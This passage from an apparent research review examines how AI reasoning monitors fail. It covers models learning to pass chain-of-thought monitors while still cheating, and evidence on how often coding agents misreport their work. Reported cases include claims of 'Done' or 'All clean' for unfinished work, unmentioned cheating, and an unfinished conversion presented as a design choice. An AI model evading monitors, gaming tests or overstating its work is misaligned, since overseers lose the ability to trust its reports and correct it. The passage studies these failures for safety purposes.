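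The monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks when the model also earned a reward for passing the monitor. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps of training, then went back to cheating once its reasoning could get past the monitor.

Adding the reward for mutual information kept the monitor's accuracy high in the coding and mathematics tasks, but less clearly so in Lean. The model stopped cheating in the coding task, never cheated in mathematics, and still cheated in Lean, but less than before. The new reward only makes the reasoning and the answer depend on each other more closely. It is defined without reference to cheating, and nobody has to label examples of it.

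A separate model also scored the finished models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how fully it accounts for the answer). The table gives the coverage scores.

| Reward during training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

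Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case. The worst of this reasoning would have been as clear to a reader as the best, so clarity isn't a sign that nothing important is missing. Coverage isn't a very good sign either, because in mathematics the reward for passing the monitor raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 while the monitor's accuracy fell.

As the theory predicts, a high estimate doesn't guarantee disclosure. In Lean, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy were barely correlated. In a further test with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, Anwar and colleagues told the model that its evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimate rose by about a quarter. They regard the change in the estimate as too small to matter, and a judge classed only 0.9% of the responses as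 deliberate gaming. I'm less reassured, because repeating an answer doesn't show an overseer how the model reached it.

The estimate also relies on the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a code only the model can read would in principle score well. The analysis covers only properties of the output. It doesn't apply to, for example, whether the agent suspected it was being tested, which may not show in the code it writes.

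### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

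OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both with and without encouragement to evade monitoring. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, a limit the necessity argument would predict.

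Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because The Stack also quotes OpenAI as finding Astra significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths. But the results don't show that Astra selectively leaves out what an overseer would object to. To show that, we would need to know whether it also writes less about harmless decisions of similar difficulty. A model that had learned to do more work without writing it down would probably leave out both kinds of decision.

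One possible cause is Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times and so allow more computation before the model writes each word. According to Fortune (2026), this alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow how their models reasoned, though they were not necessarily worried about its effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If models move more of their reasoning out of the text, customers will learn less from even a perfect summary of it.

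### Comparing summaries with their sources

None of these experiments compares raw reasoning with the summary a customer sees. Chen, Benton and colleagues studied the chain of thought itself, as did Anwar and colleagues. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of open-weight models with their final answers. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but these experiments don't measure how often a summary keeps an admission that appears in the raw reasoning.

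Omissions by the model and the summariser compound. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it uses one, and the summariser keeps four out of five of those mentions. A customer who sees only the summary then finds the hint in 20% of the cases where the model used it. When the hint is missing, she cannot tell whether the model never mentioned it or the summariser removed it, although only the first would be evidence about the model.

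A developer could measure the second loss fairly easily. It could apply the conditional omission test and the budget test to summaries of reasoning that contains an admission, such as an admission of having rewritten a test. If the summaries omitted admissions more often than comparable harmless decisions, and still omitted them when allowed to be longer, the developer would have found selective omission in its own product. It could also give the same monitor the raw text and then the summary, and report how many violations the monitor missed with each.

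Outsiders can do only part of this. They can run the experiment on an open-weight model, whose full reasoning they can read, but they would have to supply the summariser. The result would show how that summariser treats admissions, not how OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's does. Customers of those companies can't find out by asking for more detail. OpenAI's guide lists "concise" and "detailed" summaries, but the settings vary by model, and the guide's example of each is for a different model. An engineer who wanted to run the budget test on her own agent's reasoning might have only one summary length to choose from.

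## Observations of deployed systems

OverclaimBench's rates come from unusually tedious jobs, so they don't show what the billing engineer should expect on an ordinary night. Records of real work are a better guide, but nobody plants the defects or lists the files in advance. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct what happened from logs, and they often rely on a user having noticed that something was wrong.

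### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with the records of what the agents had done. The records come from SWE-chat, a public collection of session logs that developers agreed to share. According to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code accounted for 85% of the sessions in the April 2026 release and 68.8% in a larger September version, so the findings mostly describe one company's product.

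To estimate how often reports go wrong, Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't place, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and command records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established, but not merely because no test had been run.

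They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. The true share may be higher, because the total includes reports with claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute. The figure also excludes pure omissions, so the billing report, which contains no false claim, would count as faithful.

### How a real push became "Done"

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. These cases contained 395 disputed claims, of which 339 had good enough records to classify.

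| Kind of error | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent said all changes were in place, but part of the page still had the old controls |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
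| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credited a healthy server to its new fix, but the server was running an older version |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which passed. It then pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch of the main project, while the pull request took its contents from the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed.

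The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent inspected the pull request and tried pushing to a different branch name, which made no difference. Eventually it found the contributor's copy, pushed the work there and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

A claim-to-evidence ledger would have matched the tests and the push to real events, leaving only "Done" unsupported. The length limit doesn't justify leaving out the branch, since naming it would have taken only a few more words. But the agent probably wasn't hiding anything. It needed several attempts to find out where the work should have gone, which suggests that it didn't know when it wrote the report. Under AgentDecept's rules, this would be falsification rather than concealment.

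Another case is harder to classify. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The agent may have filtered the output just to save space. But under AgentDecept's knowledge rule, this can't count as concealment if the error never reached the agent, so an agent could avoid being classed as concealing errors by not reading the full output.

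### A detector for unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and check each against the agent's records. Its instructions draw on the four kinds of error. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

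FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For the simple question, the figures were 60% and 79%. Macro-F1 combines these two rates into one score for unfaithful claims, then averages it with the same score for faithful claims. On this measure, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple question 80.42%. Judging by the published rates, about one claim in five was unfaithful.

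In one report, an agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries appear as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which asking the simple question didn't reveal. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file was there.

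These scores may overstate the detector's performance, since the same researchers designed its checks and labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the checks and labels may share errors. Like a claim-to-evidence ledger, FaithDetector misses most omissions. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding a system only for avoiding false claims would favour omission.

### What a correction costs

In the admitted cases, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. The recorded time covers the model's responses and commands but not the gaps before the next user message, when the user may be reading or testing the work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from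 other sessions.

Much of this effort isn't avoidable loss in the sense used here. In the pull request case, someone would have had to push the work to the contributor's copy even if the first report had been accurate. The false report only added the effort of finding out that the job was unfinished. But the averages leave out false claims that nobody challenged, which may have done more harm in the end.

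### What users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model found the episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of these. Only breaking an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could fall into more than one category.

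The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as misalignment became less frequent overall. But the rise wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools. Self-reporting problems made up a larger share in command-line tools, which accounted for more of the later sessions, so the shift toward those tools could explain part of the increase.

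It is often hard to tell from the logs why a report was wrong. Tang and colleagues had a model assign causes, and in 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes it couldn't determine one. The causes it could choose from included ambiguous instructions, acting too early and losing earlier context, but not an intention to mislead, so the study couldn't have identified concealment even if a log had contained evidence of it. The model that searched for episodes also read long agent turns with the middle cut out, which may have removed some of the evidence.

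In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used complaints that people had posted on Reddit. From 163,487 posts, they identified 6,623 instances of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected, and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Categories | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping too early | 3 | 29.0% |
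| Departing from instructions or plans | 4 | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | 6 | 15.7% |
| Poor social behaviour, such as flattery | 4 | 6.8% |
| Exposing private information | 1 | 2.5% |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1 | 1.9% |

The misrepresentation group includes 679 instances of agents giving a false account of their own actions. One user found that an agent hadn't updated one of the 15 files it reported updating. Agents misdescribed the environment they were working in in another 213 instances, their own tools in 204, and the sources they cited in 52.

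These counts show what people post about, which may differ greatly from what happens to them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users had experienced it. The users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they rated false accounts of an agent's actions as both serious and hard to notice. Posts may therefore undercount the failures that matter most to an overseer.

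### Anthropic's system cards

A developer can examine sessions whether or not anyone complained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 sessions in which people used a near-final Mythos 5 for daily work in Claude Code. Claude screened the sessions for conduct that a competent employee would avoid, and people then grouped the results. Mythos 5 stated unverified guesses as fact 41 times, and 16 times it claimed that work was done or verified when it wasn't.

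That is fewer than two false claims of completion per 100 sessions. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 is far more honest than the agents in SWE-chat, because the screening picked out conspicuous lapses, while Yang and colleagues checked reports claim by claim. The screening might have missed a report that claimed infinite scroll when the agent had built a button.

According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Claude Fable 5 overclaimed in 74% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. A model can apparently do well on its developer's test of honest summaries and still make false claims about a long job.

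Anthropic's other cards from 2026 also report both progress and remaining problems. *Section 4a*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Claude Opus 4.7 still sometimes claimed to have finished a task it had only partly done, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports an overall decline in misleading claims of success. None of these statements gives a rate for ordinary use.

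The Mythos Preview card also has evidence about motive that a user's log can't contain. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity while it was breaking rules. According to *Section 4a*, they regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment, even when the written reasoning gave no sign of either. This is suggestive, but a model might represent concealment because the idea is relevant to its situation, without intending to conceal anything.

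### Greenblatt's case reports

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and failed to mention that they had cheated.

One of his examples closely resembles the skipped tests. He had an agent set up some new machines with an existing script. The script produced errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked why, the agent knew that the script had failed. Neither the length limit nor ignorance can explain the omission, because "the script failed" is only three words long and the agent had seen the errors.

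In another example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation without waiting for another to finish. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which made an unfinished job sound like a design choice. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

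He also asked a model to merge several solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. One of them blatantly cheated. The summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but the model didn't mention the cheating until he asked.

In all three cases the model revealed the omission when asked directly, so it could recognise the problem, at least then. The question may also have influenced the answer. Greenblatt mentions that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one, and one model kept asking him where the problem was when there wasn't any. A model might therefore admit to a fault it doesn't have. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by checking admitted errors against the records.

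Greenblatt thinks the likely cause is training that rewards apparent success on tasks that are hard to check, and he doesn't believe the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He warns that his use was unusual because he gave the models very hard tasks and left them unsupervised for long periods. He estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks.

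In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a reader who works at an AI company argued that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less certain that they don't strategically cover them up. Another reader thought Greenblatt had understated the problem, arguing that everything he described fits models that do whatever training would have rewarded. A third reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then dismissed the failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether this was true.

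A model that tells the truth only when asked is better than one that lies, but the overseer still has to think of the question. The billing engineer could at least ask a standard question every morning, such as whether the agent had skipped or changed any tests.

### Errors that make the agent look worse

None of these sources reports how often agents made their work look worse than it was. Yang and colleagues have a category for overstated success but none for understated success. The cases they included would contain few examples of it, because a user who is told that a fix may not work and then finds that it does has little reason to complain.

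Suppose an agent overstates its success 100 times and understates it 100 times, and users challenge 40 of the overstatements and two of the understatements. About 95% of the challenged claims would then be overstatements, even though the agent erred equally often in both directions. The 69.3% figure therefore can't show that agents err more often in their own favour.

The random sample avoids this problem, because a report could be included without anyone having complained about it. Its rules would also have caught some understatements, such as a report that two tests had failed when both had passed. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the errors in the 162 unfaithful reports were overstatements or understatements, though they do suggest an evaluation that compares overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work. Sorting the errors in the 162 reports this way would be a useful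 next step.

Mittal and colleagues report one possible error in the other direction. An agent told a user that it couldn't send email, although it had a connection to Gmail. This understates what the agent can do, but it also excuses the agent from a task, so we can't say the error went against its interest. Greenblatt comes closest to commenting on the direction of errors, writing that he virtually never saw a model say it might have done a poor job. This is only one person's impression, but he was looking at the work himself and not at a collection of complaints.

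Someone who runs a security company replied that when models scan customers' code for flaws and find none, they tend to report trivial non-problems instead. This is the opposite of playing problems down, but a security scan looks successful when it finds flaws. A tendency to make the work look successful would explain both behaviors, while a general habit of optimism would not.

### Why the rates differ

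The published rates run from under 2% to over 80%, largely because they are shares of different things.

| Source | Rate | Share of what | How cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled reports | Researchers checked the claims |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes with a complaint | A developer objected |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% (false accounts of actions) | Failures described on Reddit | A user posted |
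| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 16 instances | 886 sessions | Claude screened the sessions |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Reports on incomplete reviews | A program found the unread files |

Tang and colleagues' percentage amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions would contain one, even if each episode came from a different session. Yang and colleagues examined only one report per session and found unfaithful claims in about twice that share of sessions. The two sets of sessions only partly overlap, but we would expect a gap like this if users overlook many false claims or don't bother to object.

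OverclaimBench's rate is so high partly because it leaves out the reviews that agents finished. Agents overclaimed in about 36% of all 1,140 runs, which is almost the same as the share of unfaithful reports in SWE-chat. The similarity is a coincidence, since Smyth and colleagues counted one kind of false claim in jobs chosen to produce it, while Yang and colleagues counted every kind in whatever work developers requested.

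The billing engineer needs a different rate. Of the nights when the agent did something she would object to, she wants to know how many had reports that left it out. The conditional omission test would also require the rate for comparable harmless facts. Calculating either rate requires searching the records of every sampled night, including those when nobody complained. OverclaimBench does this for unread files. Tang and colleagues and Mittal and colleagues start from complaints, and Yang and colleagues start from claims, so their counts miss any skipped test that the agent never mentions and no user discovers.
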